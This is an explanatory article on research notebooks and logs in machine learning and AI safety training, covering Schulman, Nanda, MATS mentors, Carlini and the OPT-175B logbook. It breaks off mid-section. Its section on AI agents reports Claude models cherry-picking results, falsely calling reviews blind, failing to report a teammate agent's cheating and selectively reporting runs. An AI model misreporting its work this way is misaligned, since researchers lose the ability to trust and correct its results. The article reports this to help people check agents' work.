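# Keeping a research notebook: John Schulman's advice and its use in AI safety training

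## John Schulman's notebook: daily entries and a regular review

A research notebook, or research log, is a dated record of a researcher's work, ideas and results, which the researcher updates as the work goes on and rereads at intervals. It is useful in machine learning because a project can involve dozens of small experiments, and a month later it is hard to remember the reason for each one. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, John Schulman (2020) strongly advised newcomers to the field to keep a notebook. People who train AI safety researchers give similar advice.

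In machine learning, "notebook" can also mean a computational notebook, such as a Jupyter notebook, which is a file that holds runnable code and shows its output, such as a number or a plot, underneath. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* discusses this kind of notebook and reports that AI agents were far more effective at experiments when they had a Jupyter notebook to work in. Such a file makes a poor history of the research because rerunning a piece of code replaces the old output. Someone could keep a research notebook inside Jupyter by dating the entries and leaving old results alone, but they would still have to write down the reasons for each experiment and reread the entries.

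### The guide and its readers

Schulman co-founded OpenAI, where he headed the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) that led to ChatGPT. He is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

Schulman wrote the guide in December 2017 for the OpenAI Fellows program, which took people with little background in the field, and posted it on his website on 24 January 2020. *OpenAI Fellows* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman) offered up to six places in the September 2018 cohort. When the first cohort finished that December, OpenAI (2018) said its six members had gone from machine-learning beginners to core contributors in a six-month apprenticeship. Their expertise included theoretical physics and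 bioengineering. The guide's first readers were therefore able people who were new to this kind of research and had about half a year to produce something, which may be why so much of the guide is about how to spend one's time.

When Schulman wrote his advice, he had kept a notebook through five years of graduate school and two years at OpenAI, and he called it "tremendously helpful". During those years he worked on TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He doesn't credit the notebook with either. His account is one very successful researcher's report on his own habit, and he doesn't compare himself with equally good colleagues who didn't keep a notebook.

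The notebook is also a fairly small part of the guide. Schulman names three keys to success: working on the right problems, making continual progress on them, and growing as a researcher. The notebook comes under the second. He ranks the ability to choose problems above raw technical skill. A researcher can keep a careful notebook on an unimportant problem, and Schulman thinks clever, hard-working people fail to do great research mainly because they work on such problems.

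### The procedure

Schulman writes one notebook entry for each day, recording what he is doing, any ideas he has, and his experimental results, with the plots and tables pasted in. Pasting them in matters because a line like "the larger model did better" is of little use three months later without the table showing how much better it did and on which tasks. He doesn't prescribe any software or length for the entries.

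Every one or two weeks he does a review. He reads all of his daily entries since the last one and condenses them into a summary, which usually has four sections:

- experimental findings;
- insights, which may come from him, from colleagues or from something he read;
- code progress, meaning what he implemented;
- next steps and future work.

The division is useful because daily entries are chronological, and people rarely want to look things up in that order. A finding from Monday and the Thursday result that undermines it may be several pages apart in the notebook, but they appear under the same heading in the review. Separating code progress from findings also helps because a week of programming can feel like a week of results, and an empty findings section shows that it wasn't.

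After the review, he often looks at the previous week to see whether he followed up on everything he thought of then. This catches ideas that a researcher wrote down and then forgot, which condensing the latest week's entries would miss because the ideas don't appear in them.

Schulman sometimes copies material from the notebook into other notes, such as a separate list of backburner ideas and projects. This keeps those ideas available without mixing them with next week's tasks. The daily entry and the review are the fixed parts of his routine. He looks back "often" and copies material "sometimes", so a reader who occasionally skips either step is still doing roughly what he does.

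TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a profile page in Chinese, summarises a video in which he apparently recommends a newer step, pasting one's notebook into a language model for feedback. The page doesn't quote him directly on this, and "notebook" could just as well mean a Jupyter file, so it is weak evidence of how he works now.

### Three benefits he claims

The first benefit of a notebook is that the researcher can record ideas as they occur and return to them later. Schulman adds that when he rereads his entries during the review, he often fills in a missing piece of a puzzle that had not occurred to him at the time. He doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that by then he has another week's results and is reading several days' entries together. If so, a researcher who keeps a notebook but never rereads it would miss most of the benefit.

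The second is about finding results again. Schulman observes that conclusions, such as which hyperparameters made a difference, are easy to forget. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training starts, such as how large a correction the program makes after each batch of examples. A project may have a dozen of them, and a researcher who has just learned which ones matter may not expect to forget. Keeping everything in one notebook leaves only one place to search, and the reviews shorten the search. Five entries a week for 48 working weeks a year add up to 1,680 entries over the seven years Schulman describes, while a review every two weeks adds up to 168. Reading 168 summaries is tedious but possible, and each leads back to the days it covers.

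The third benefit he gives is that the notebook shows researchers how they spend their time. Reviewing a week's entries may show that they didn't get much done and need to manage their time better. Reviewing several months of entries can reveal a pattern that no single week would show. They may have been jumping between ideas, probably for reasons that seemed sensible at the time, and have a few half-finished projects, none pursued long enough to yield a notable result.

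### Switching problems too often

That longer view is relevant to the guide's next piece of advice, which is about when to switch problems. In Schulman's experience, researchers more often fail by switching too frequently and giving up on promising ideas than by switching too rarely.

Schulman reasons that in machine learning, an idea that could work may show no promising results because one detail is wrong, while other ideas will fail however long anyone works on them. Researchers can't easily tell which kind they have, so it is hard to know whether they have tried hard enough. During this long effort, a new idea often looks better, partly because nobody has tried it yet. Schulman says to go ahead and try new ideas that are quick to test and have a large potential upside. More commonly, he warns, the first results on the new idea will also disappoint, and it will need the same sustained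 effort as the old one. A researcher who moves on at that point every time will go through the discouraging early stage of many projects without getting results from any of them.

Schulman's own career fits this reasonably well, though he tells the story to make a point about setting one's own goals. As a graduate student he wanted a simulated 3D robot to learn to run from scratch, and he had settled on policy gradient methods, which adjust a program's behaviour directly. Then DeepMind showed a program that learned Atari games with Q-learning, which estimates how good each possible action is, and many researchers took up Q-learning. Schulman had already explored it and concluded that it was a bad approach for his locomotion tasks, so he kept working on policy gradients, which led to TRPO and later PPO. The second benefit he describes is having this kind of earlier negative conclusion available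 when it is needed. He doesn't say whether he looked it up in a notebook or remembered it.

He wasn't against switching as such. Halfway through his doctorate, he moved from robots that tie knots and fold clothes to reinforcement learning. But by then the knot project had produced influential work on trajectory optimization, which is planning a good path for a robot's movements.

Schulman's rule of thumb is that a researcher looking back over a period of months should find lots of small dead ends, but should have spent most of the time on projects that yielded a deliverable such as a paper or a blog post. A researcher who spent a substantial fraction of the time on half-finished projects should make a stronger effort to follow through. Schulman counts a project as half-finished if it was not a definite failure but the researcher abandoned it for a newer idea. Applying the rule therefore requires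 knowing why each project stopped. An entry written that day is more reliable than memory, provided it gives the reason, because almost everyone can find a good reason afterwards for having given something up.

A weakness of the rule is that a blog post on a trivial question counts as a deliverable. The rule measures follow-through, and the rest of the guide covers how to choose a problem. The rule also sets no limit on how many weeks of failure are enough. The next section covers Neel Nanda's advice to safety researchers on when to drop a project.

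Schulman suggests that people who can't resist new ideas set aside a fixed amount of time, say one day a week, for something totally different from their main project. He compares this to epsilon-greedy exploration in reinforcement learning, where a program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but picks one at random a small fraction (epsilon) of the time. He admits he hasn't tried this schedule himself.

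### An invented week

This example and its numbers are invented. A student is training a small neural network to sort photographs into ten kinds of object. She has 5,000 photographs for training and has held back another 2,000 to measure accuracy. She wants to know whether it helps to use augmentation, which here means adding flipped and cropped copies of the training photographs. The relevant hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network.

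Her previous review ended with a plan to run a proper baseline and to check the cat and dog labels by hand. She chose those labels because 40 of the 60 most confident mistakes of a rough first model involved cats or dogs. She then wrote these five entries.

- Monday: Baseline at learning rate 0.001, no augmentation. Three runs, identical except for the random starting point: 70.7%, 71.2%, 71.7%. Average 71.2%.
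- Tuesday: Other learning rates, one run each, still no augmentation. 0.0003 gives 68.9%. 0.003 gives 74.0%. At 0.01 training blows up. Use 0.003 from now on.
- Wednesday: No runs. Wrote the flip and crop code. Fixed a bug that was cropping the held-back photographs as well. Idea: could the network learn for itself which crops to use?
- Thursday: First run with augmentation, starting from Monday's settings file. 72.9%, against 71.2% for the baseline. It works!
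- Friday: Harsher crops, 72.4%. Slightly worse, so mild crops are best. Start writing up the 1.7-point gain on Monday?

On Friday afternoon she reads all five and writes her review.

- Experimental findings: Without augmentation, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 added 2.8 points (71.2% to 74.0%, one run). At 0.001, augmentation added 1.7 points (71.2% to 72.9%, one run). No run has both.
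- Insights: Thursday's and Friday's runs used the old learning rate by mistake. The best augmented model is worse than Tuesday's plain one. Harsh and mild crops differ by 0.5 points, but Monday's identical runs spread over a full point, so that comparison settles nothing.
- Code progress: Flips and crops work, and the held-back photographs stay untouched. The settings file still has the old learning rate.
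- Next steps: Correct the file. Do three runs with augmentation and three without, all at 0.003. No write-up yet.

In the review, she recovered a result from Tuesday, when she had found the better learning rate and resolved to use it. Two days later she had copied an old file and forgotten. Without the review, she would have started writing up a gain over a baseline she had already beaten. Augmentation may or may not still help at a learning rate of 0.003, but she now knows which runs she needs to find out.

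Next she looks at the previous week and finds the task about the cat and dog labels. None of the five new entries mentions it, so she would have missed it if she had only condensed those entries. She adds it to Monday's list, with a limit of 100 photographs. Wednesday's idea about learned crops would mean a new project, so she puts it on the backburner list.

Suppose she carries on like this for 26 weeks and then reads back through her reviews. She counts 15 weeks on the photograph project, which became a paper, 4 weeks on small dead ends, and 7 weeks on two projects she dropped when something newer came up. She meets one part of Schulman's rule, since 58% of her time led to a deliverable. The dropped projects took 27%, and she has to judge whether that is a "substantial fraction", because he sets no threshold. She can then check her entries from the weeks when she dropped them. If they give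 a reason, such as a result that ruled the idea out, she can count the 7 weeks as dead ends. If they show only excitement about the next idea, she has the problem Schulman describes.

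## Research logs in AI safety training: Neel Nanda's advice and MATS

Schulman keeps nearly everything in one notebook and sorts it when he rereads it. Neel Nanda, who has trained dozens of AI safety researchers, tells beginners to keep several separate records. He also wants them to give up most of their early projects after a week or two.

Nanda's field is mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models through their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input). He was at Google DeepMind in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He also mentors at MATS, a full-time fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, and says Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows. In 2025 he published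 several guides for people who want to learn his field, whether or not they are at MATS. His advice on keeping records is scattered through these guides, usually a line or two at a time.

### Nanda's separate records

Nanda tells learners to make a habit of logging their findings, and suggests using a Slack or Discord channel. This is part of his advice on exploration, the stage when a researcher has no firm hypothesis yet and wants to learn as much as possible per hour. He thinks a learner whose experiments run quickly should aim for a new plot every few minutes. At one every five minutes, a three-hour session gives 36 plots, and writing a full entry on each could take longer than the experiments. Posting a plot to a channel with a one-line comment takes seconds, and the app adds the date and time.

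Few people will want to reread all 36, so Nanda recommends a separate highlights document for the particularly interesting results. He says this document makes connections easier to spot. Two related results may be 50 messages apart in the channel but only a few lines apart in the highlights.

He also recommends a running list of "things I believe to be true". Whenever learners think they have more or less proved or refuted a hypothesis, they add it to the list with the experiments and results behind it. Nanda doesn't say why this should be separate from the highlights, but his warning elsewhere that exciting results are more likely than dull ones to be false is a good reason. A highlights document collects exciting results, so it probably has more than its share of errors.

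Suppose a learner finds a pattern in a model's activations that separates French sentences from English ones 95% of the time. She posts the plot in her log and copies it into her highlights. The next day she wonders whether the pattern only responds to accented letters. She removes the accents and accuracy falls to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. She writes on her list of beliefs that the pattern mostly tracks accents, and puts both experiments next to it. If she had kept only the highlights, she might still believe she had found how the model represents French.

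Nanda suggests keeping another long-running document for idle curiosities and anything that looked odd, which learners can go through when they need project ideas. He also suggests an occasional time audit, in which they record what they are doing for a day or two with a tool such as Toggl, then ask what was inefficient and how they could do it 10% faster next time. He says the aim is to find things to fix, such as a tedious task that a short piece of code could do, rather than to feel guilty.

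| What the researcher wants to keep or check | Nanda | Schulman |
|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day results | Research log, possibly a chat channel | Daily entry |
| The most interesting results | Highlights document | Findings section of the review |
| Conclusions and their evidence | List of "things I believe to be true" | Findings and insights sections of the review |
| Ideas for later | Document of curiosities | Daily entry, sometimes copied to a backburner list |
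| Use of time | Weekly review and occasional audit | Rereading weeks or months of entries |
| Mistakes | A question in the weekly review | No set place |

Both systems involve keeping much the same material, but researchers sort it at different times. Schulman sorts it when he reviews all his entries, up to two weeks later. Nanda's learners pick out highlights as they see them, which is quicker, but they can miss a result whose importance only becomes clear later. The student in the invented week, for example, probably wouldn't have called Tuesday's learning rate a highlight, and would have found it again only by rereading the full entries.

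The full log's dated entries also show which results researchers had before they formulated a claim and which came afterwards. Nanda advises tracking this because a prediction that comes true is better evidence than an explanation made up to fit existing results. A shorter document, such as a list of beliefs, shows the order only if the researcher copies the dates across.

### The weekly review

Nanda says a weekly review "can be incredibly useful", and he offers these questions for it:

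- What is my goal right now?
- What progress have I made towards it?
- What has taken the most time recently?
- What has blocked me?
- What mistakes have I made, and how could I change my approach so they don't happen again?
- What am I confused about?
- Am I missing something?

Schulman's review summarises the work, while Nanda's questions are mostly about the researcher's decisions. By answering the first question, a learner might realise that a week of solid findings had little to do with the project's goal. To make that check easier, Nanda writes down a goal for the whole project (which usually takes months), a sub-goal for the next few weeks and an objective for the next few days.

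Nanda's questions don't include a step for rereading the log, and learners could answer all of them from memory. That seems a weakness, because people are poor at remembering what took up their time. By Friday, they may have forgotten a mistake that wasted an hour on Monday. Schulman avoids this problem by rereading his entries first, though none of his headings is about mistakes. A researcher could easily combine the two methods by rereading the log and then answering Nanda's questions.

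### Pivoting by default

Nanda and Schulman disagree most about what to do after a disappointing review. Nanda's training plan starts with at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that, the learner works in sprints of one or two weeks, ending each with an hour or two on a post-mortem before deciding whether to continue or pivot to a different project. The default is to pivot unless the project looks truly promising. Even during a sprint, Nanda says, two days without learning anything new is reason to seriously consider doing something else. Schulman, by contrast, thinks researchers more often fail by switching too much.

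The learner's stage explains part of this. Nanda tells beginners that their first project was probably badly chosen, because the ability to pick good problems takes months or years to develop. They lose little by abandoning a bad project if they have already learned what they can from it. He also warns that novices often become convinced of an idea well before they can tell a good idea from a bad one. But the learner's stage can't be the whole explanation, because Schulman was also writing for newcomers and gave different advice.

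The speed of the experiments probably explains much of the rest. Nanda noted in a comment on a guide to research workflows that the time between experiments in mechanistic interpretability is often a few minutes, or even seconds. A learner who runs 20 a day has tried 200 things by the end of a two-week sprint. Schulman's experience was in reinforcement learning, where a training run can take hours or days, so he might have had ten results in the same two weeks. Two weeks of failure is therefore much better evidence against an idea in Nanda's field than in Schulman's, although neither has measured how often researchers give up too early.

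Schulman and Nanda also have different reasons for switching in mind. Schulman objects to dropping an unfinished idea because a newer one looks more attractive, while Nanda objects to staying with a project that has stopped teaching the researcher anything. Nanda also warns against flitting between ideas, and says that some people get stuck in rabbit holes while others need the opposite advice.

A learner can follow both Nanda's default and Schulman's rule of thumb. With 26 weeks, she could pivot after each of three two-week sprints, then spend the other 20 weeks on a fourth project and publish it. She would have followed Nanda's default three times and spent 77% of her time on a deliverable, which meets Schulman's rule. If she instead pivoted after each of 13 sprints and wrote up none of them, she would have spent half a year practising only how to start projects. Written post-mortems should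 show which reason she had for each pivot.

### Bringing the log to a mentor

Fellows at MATS can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and some contact over Slack in between. For most of the week the mentor can't see what the fellow is doing, so the mentor relies heavily on what the fellow brings to the meeting.

Alan Cooney, who leads a team assessing the risks of advanced AI at the British government's AI Security Institute, reviews fellows' research logs in their meetings with him. His stream (a group of fellows working on one mentor's research agenda) is about AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is working against its users. His MATS page, *Alan Cooney*, lists one-hour weekly meetings "for going through your research log", along with high-level guidance. Cooney adds that daily updates on Slack are very useful, and he typically answers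 questions within two days.

A mentor who goes through a fellow's log can see the runs that failed and the reasons for trying them, which the fellow may leave out of a spoken account of the week because those runs seem unimportant. An experienced mentor may notice that a "failed" run had a bug, or that the third experiment made the fourth unnecessary. But a fellow who knows that the mentor will read every entry may stop writing down half-formed ideas and embarrassing errors, and the MATS page doesn't say how Cooney deals with that.

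Boyd Kane, a fellow from January to March 2026, had a different arrangement with his mentors, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Every Thursday morning he and his teammate had just under an hour to present the week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. They used slides, and Kane recommends keeping a single deck with each week's slides at the front, so that earlier work is there if it comes up. He also suggests an appendix with examples of the prompts and training data.

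After 12 weeks, a deck like that is a fairly good history of the project. But it contains what the fellows chose to show their mentors, and Kane mildly regrets not also keeping a log of his mistakes. He kept making some of the same ones when setting up experiments, each time thinking he wouldn't do it again, and had to rerun experiments that were otherwise sound. He doesn't think the lack of a log set him back much. Nanda's weekly question about mistakes might have helped, but a written list would help more, because it shows when an error repeats one from a month ago.

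Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) describes both a log and a slide deck. Perez, an Anthropic researcher who mentors at MATS, often starts a document while his experiments are running and adds plots, statistics and his conclusions as the results come in. He finds the document useful as a record for himself, for discussion in weekly meetings and as a reference for other people. If the log is very detailed, he suggests making a cleaner version for others.

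He doesn't ask the people he supervises to do the same. By default, he asks them for a Slack message after roughly every full day of work, covering what they did last, what they will do next and anything blocking them. For weekly meetings he wants slides, because he finds them easier to follow than a text-heavy document. He also asks for full context with each result, because one or two missing details can make an experiment impossible to interpret, and he might not read the clarification for another 12 hours. A fellow who had noted those details in a log could copy them into the message.

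Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, the guide that Nanda commented on, don't ask for a personal log either. John Hughes, a former MATS fellow who wrote most of it, describes a shared table in Notion, a note-taking program. Each experiment gets a row with its name, the people involved and its status, and each row opens onto a page where they quickly paste in figures and thoughts. The page can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow it. The team goes back to these pages when preparing slides or starting to write a paper. The table serves many of the same purposes as a log, but it is organised by experiment, so a reader can easily find out what happened in one experiment but would find it harder to work out why the team moved from that one to the next.

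MATS doesn't appear to require a log. MATS says that fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. Of the seven streams described on its summer 2026 page, only Cooney's mentions a research log, and its descriptions of eight autumn streams mention none. Fellows in the other streams may still have kept logs, since the description of Nanda's own stream doesn't mention them even though he recommends one to every learner.

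### How far the advice came from Schulman

The clearest case of Schulman's influence is *Logging Research*, a blog post by Yaowen Ye, whose doctoral research at UC Berkeley is about how people can oversee AI systems. Ye started a research log after someone passed on Schulman's article, and says so in the first paragraph.

Ye keeps the log in Notion, with one set of pages for days and another for weekly reviews. Each daily page has three sections:

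- What to do next, a task list whose unfinished items move to the next day's page.
- What was done, with as much detail as possible.
- Random ideas, from papers, conversations or the shower.

Moving unfinished tasks forward every day serves the same purpose as Schulman's review of the previous week, but more reliably, because a forgotten task keeps reappearing until Ye does it or deletes it.

Ye also logs for a different reason than Schulman, who mainly wants to recover ideas and results. Ye rereads the log to learn better research habits, and compares it to the recordings athletes watch to study their own play. Ye believes that the log and the weekly reviews make this learning significantly more effective but, like Schulman, is describing a personal habit.

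Ye asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to summarize the week's random ideas. The summary was a decent reminder of them, but Ye calls it vague. It grouped the ideas under five broad headings and included praise for the log's "deep engagement with critical questions", which doesn't help a researcher decide what to try next. A current model would probably do better, but a researcher who reads only the summary misses the chance to make new connections while rereading the entries.

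There is no comparable evidence for Nanda, who doesn't mention Schulman where he recommends a log, a highlights document or a weekly review. He credits other people for related advice, pointing readers to Jacob Steinhardt on how to prioritise research and thanking Chris Olah for inspiring some exercises. He may have read Schulman's guide and forgotten where the idea came from, or he may not have needed a source for something as ordinary as writing down results.

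A link between Nanda and Cooney is easier to imagine, because MATS says that Nanda supervised Cooney when Cooney was in the programme. Cooney could have picked up the habit then, or he could equally have brought it from his earlier work as an investment consultant and company founder. Neither man has described where his practice came from.

Similar advice appears outside MATS. In *Rylan's Approach to Research*, the machine-learning researcher Rylan Schaeffer asks his collaborators to keep a daily personal research journal and a slide deck of key results. That is close to Nanda's log and highlights document, and it would have given Kane somewhere to record his mistakes. Anyone who runs many experiments and has to explain them every week will need both a full record and a short one, so the resemblance isn't good evidence that either researcher copied the other.

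## Other formats: an ideas file, a team logbook and automatic records

Schulman and Nanda both start from a full record of one person's work and pick out the important parts later. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, does most of this selection before he writes anything down.

### Carlini's ideas file

Carlini keeps a single text file, ideas.txt. Whenever he thinks of something that could become a paper, he adds it to the end. He reads the file only a few times a year, usually after finishing a project. He skims the latest entries and picks the idea that still looks most interesting. If none of them interests him, he finds something new.

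*My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (2024) contains every entry from March 2016 to December 2019, with comments written in hindsight. The roughly 60 entries average a little more than one a month. Someone writing five entries a week, as Schulman's routine implies, would have produced roughly 1,000 in that time.

Carlini adds an idea to his file only if he believes it is good or might become good. He takes the reason from Stephen King, who called a writer's notebook the best way to immortalize bad ideas. The rule suits Carlini because he has no lab to hand projects to, and his field is new enough that he has far more untried ideas than time. A researcher who struggles to come up with ideas would probably do better with a looser rule.

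Schulman's review mostly avoids the problem King describes, even though he advises writing ideas down at once. The bad ideas stay in the daily entries, which few people reread after the review, and only the better ones need to go into the summary or the backburner list. The review may come too soon, though, because a researcher may still be excited about a bad idea a week later. Carlini often waits months, and he finds that the delay helps him judge ideas more objectively. By then someone else may have solved the problem, or he may no longer care about it. Someone using Schulman's method could get the same benefit by rereading the backburner list a few times a year.

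Carlini still rejected some good ideas after waiting. In one early entry, he asked whether someone could plant a backdoor in a network by training it to misclassify a few chosen inputs while handling everything else normally. He considered the project in the summer of 2017 and decided it wouldn't be interesting. Other researchers published the idea that year as BadNets, and he now thinks it would have been a great project.

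Carlini also points out that new techniques can turn an insane idea into a great one within five years. That is a good argument against his own rule, since he can't go back to an idea he never wrote down. He doesn't follow the rule strictly, and wrote down one "crazy idea" mainly so it would stop bothering him.

Carlini is the file's only reader, so he leaves out the background, and by 2024 he could no longer work out what some entries meant. One stops mid-sentence. The file also contains hardly any results and rarely records why he passed over an idea, so he had to reconstruct his reasons from memory.

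He pursued about one idea in five and got nearly ten papers out of the file, including an influential one on extracting training data from language models, though he might have written some of them without the file. He also finds that writing down an exciting idea lets him return to his current project, which should help him avoid switching projects too often, a problem Schulman warns about.

### The OPT-175B logbook

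Meta trained its language model OPT-175B at the end of 2021. When it released the model in May 2022, it also published a 114-page logbook by the engineers who took turns keeping the training going. They wrote for the next engineer on call, who might have to act on an entry within minutes.

In a Hacker News discussion that nharada started, one reader noted that the team used no special software and just added new entries at the top of a document. An engineer coming on shift would therefore see the latest problem first.

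The team used 992 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI training. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic ones. A reference page, *OPT-175B*, estimates that the job was running for only 52% to 59% of the time between the start and end of training.

Many entries are very short. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes the entries "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI". A node is one machine in the cluster, and 12.52a is the name of a run. Another entry puts the cost of idle machines at $2,500 an hour. At that price, leaving them idle for two hours while an engineer worked out what the previous shift had done would cost $5,000.

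Loss divergence was harder to deal with than a broken machine. The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and it should fall during training. When it diverges, it climbs instead, and the model may stop learning. Zhang and colleagues noticed two other signs around the same time:

- The activations in the model's final layer suddenly became much larger.
- The loss scalar crashed to zero. This is a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero, and the software lowers it when other numbers become too large to store.

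The team's main remedy was to go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and restart with a lower learning rate. They looked for a checkpoint where the loss scalar was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations would shrink rather than keep growing. Early in training, lowering the limit on the size of each correction to the model from 1.0 to 0.3 also helped.

Other attempts were less successful. Resetting the loss scalar rescued some runs but not all. The engineers also tried a simpler training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

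The next person on shift needed to know most of this. An invented handover note might read: "Loss diverged at step 41,000. The loss scalar was below 1.0 from step 40,600, so I restarted from the 40,500 checkpoint with the learning rate cut by a third. Activations are falling so far. If they climb again, go back to 40,250. Don't try SGD again; it stalled last time." Without the last two sentences, the next engineer might restart from the same checkpoint or repeat a failed experiment on 992 GPUs.

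Meta AI published the logbook to help other researchers build on the work, according to *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. *ML Engineering* (2024) includes it in a list of public logbooks and recommends them as one of the best sources for learning to deal with unstable training. Outsiders can learn about failures that a paper would cover in a sentence, but they have to work out what a name like 12.52a refers to.

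A shared log of this kind lacks much of what makes a personal notebook useful. An engineer dealing with a crash has little reason to add an idea for another project, and may not want colleagues to read about a wasted afternoon.

### What an experiment tracker records

The OPT team also used TensorBoard, a program that plots measurements such as the loss while a model trains. An experiment tracker goes further and automatically records the settings and measurements of each run. Weights & Biases and MLflow are two common ones. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* recommends logging three kinds of information:

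- parameters, such as the learning rate, the version of the code and the version of the data;
- metrics, such as the loss over time, the speed of training and the memory used;
- artifacts, meaning files such as checkpoints, plots and the full settings file.

In the invented week, a tracker would have helped the student working with photographs. It would have stored the learning rate of 0.001 beside Thursday's accuracy of 72.9%, and 0.003 beside Tuesday's 74.0%. If she had sorted her runs by accuracy on Thursday, she would have seen the plain model at the top and might have found her mistake a day earlier. But the tracker would not have shown that 0.001 was a mistake. She recorded her decision to use 0.003 from then on only in her notebook.

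Trackers usually don't record why a researcher started a run, what they expected or what they concluded. The course notes make this point about OPT, where the curves alone couldn't show why someone had changed a setting or stopped a run early. Most trackers have a box for notes, but someone has to fill it in. A useful note can be one line, such as "Expect augmentation to add at least a point at 0.003. If not, drop it." It counts as a prediction only if the researcher writes it before the run.

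A tracker may also list a run that crashed and resumed five times as six separate runs, and the researcher has to decide how to join them.

### When AI agents write the log

AI agents can now run experiments and write the notebook entries. Boyd Kane, the MATS fellow who regretted not logging his mistakes, recorded every experiment in Weights & Biases and used Anthropic's Claude for all his coding in early 2026. He found that Claude wrote working code very quickly but was unreliable at interpreting results. It cherry-picked results and dismissed negative evidence as noise. If an evaluation succeeded in two of four cases, it might attribute the two failures to chance and report that all was well.

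Kane often asked for blind reviews, in which another copy of Claude had to work out what behaviour a dataset showed without being told. Claude frequently put the name of the behaviour in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. A tracker wouldn't show this mistake, because the settings and scores could all be correct. To find it, Kane would have had to look at the instructions Claude gave the reviewer.

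In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports similar problems with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once had several agents work on the same task in parallel and asked another to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had got its high score by blatantly cheating. The merging agent didn't clearly report this, and Greenblatt wasted time on the combined version. When he asked about cheating, the agent told him immediately.

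He found this often. An agent that had skipped part of a task would usually admit it if he asked whether it had followed all the instructions. A researcher should therefore ask an agent what it skipped, which runs it left out and what went wrong before accepting its log entry. Asking other AIs to review the work also helped, but they sometimes believed a misleading write-up. They did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for.

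Both men were using models that Anthropic has since replaced, and Greenblatt mostly gave his agents difficult tasks that were hard to check. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, partly because the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had treated negative results from small tests as real findings, a mistake that can also appear in a log whose numbers are all correct.

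The numbers can also be wrong. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 research problems. They hand-checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The student would make the same kind of error by reporting 74.0% as the accuracy with augmentation, when it came from Tuesday's run without it.

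Searching the files for 74.0 would make that claim look correct. In the study, such searches accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right result. When it certified a number, human checkers agreed 92% of the time, but it certified only about a quarter of the claims. Most of the others were also correct, so a person still has to check them. Putting the run's name beside every number in a log would make this checking much quicker.

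A complete list of runs also helps reveal selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. If an agent reports one run and the tracker lists 40, the researcher at least knows to ask about the other 39.

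| Part of the notebook | What software can do | What the researcher still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, code version and measurements | Record them for every run | Join up restarted runs |
| Reason for a run and expected result | Ask for them before the run starts | Write them |
| Daily results | Draft the entry, with the name of the run beside each number | Check important numbers against the run and read some of the raw data |
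| Periodic review | Draft a summary and list unfinished tasks | Look for missing runs and failures explained away as noise, then draw the conclusions |
| Ideas | Collect them in one list | Decide which to pursue |

Researchers still have to do part of this work themselves, which limits how many experiments they can hand over. Kane settled on two Claudes working on different experiments, sometimes with a third or fourth doing small jobs such as plotting. When he tried running four full experiments at once, he couldn't keep them all in his head well enough to supervise Claude, and all four had critical logical flaws.

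## Evidence from scientific practice and psychology

Much of the support for research notebooks comes from successful people who keep one, which is weak evidence. Suppose 500 of 1,000 researchers keep a notebook, and it makes no difference to their work. If one in ten researchers does something outstanding, about 50 of them will have kept a notebook. Each could honestly write a guide recommending it, while few people would ask the other 450 notebook keepers for advice.

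Notebook keepers might also do better for reasons unrelated to the notebook. Organised people are probably more likely both to keep one and to finish their projects, and someone whose experiments are going well has more to write down. Schulman can't settle this from his own experience, because he doesn't know how his seven years with a notebook would have gone without one.

A fair test would randomly assign some new researchers to keep a notebook and compare their work with everyone else's a year later. Neither Schulman nor Ye cites such a test, and the closest experiments mostly involved patients, dieters and trainees.

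### Millikan's oil drops

Historians can compare a scientist's notebooks with the published paper, as they famously have with Robert Millikan's. Millikan won the 1923 Nobel Prize in physics largely for measuring the charge of the electron, known as e. He sprayed tiny oil drops between two metal plates and timed one drop at a time as it fell under gravity, then as it rose in an electric field. From the two speeds he calculated the drop's charge, which was always a whole-number multiple of e.

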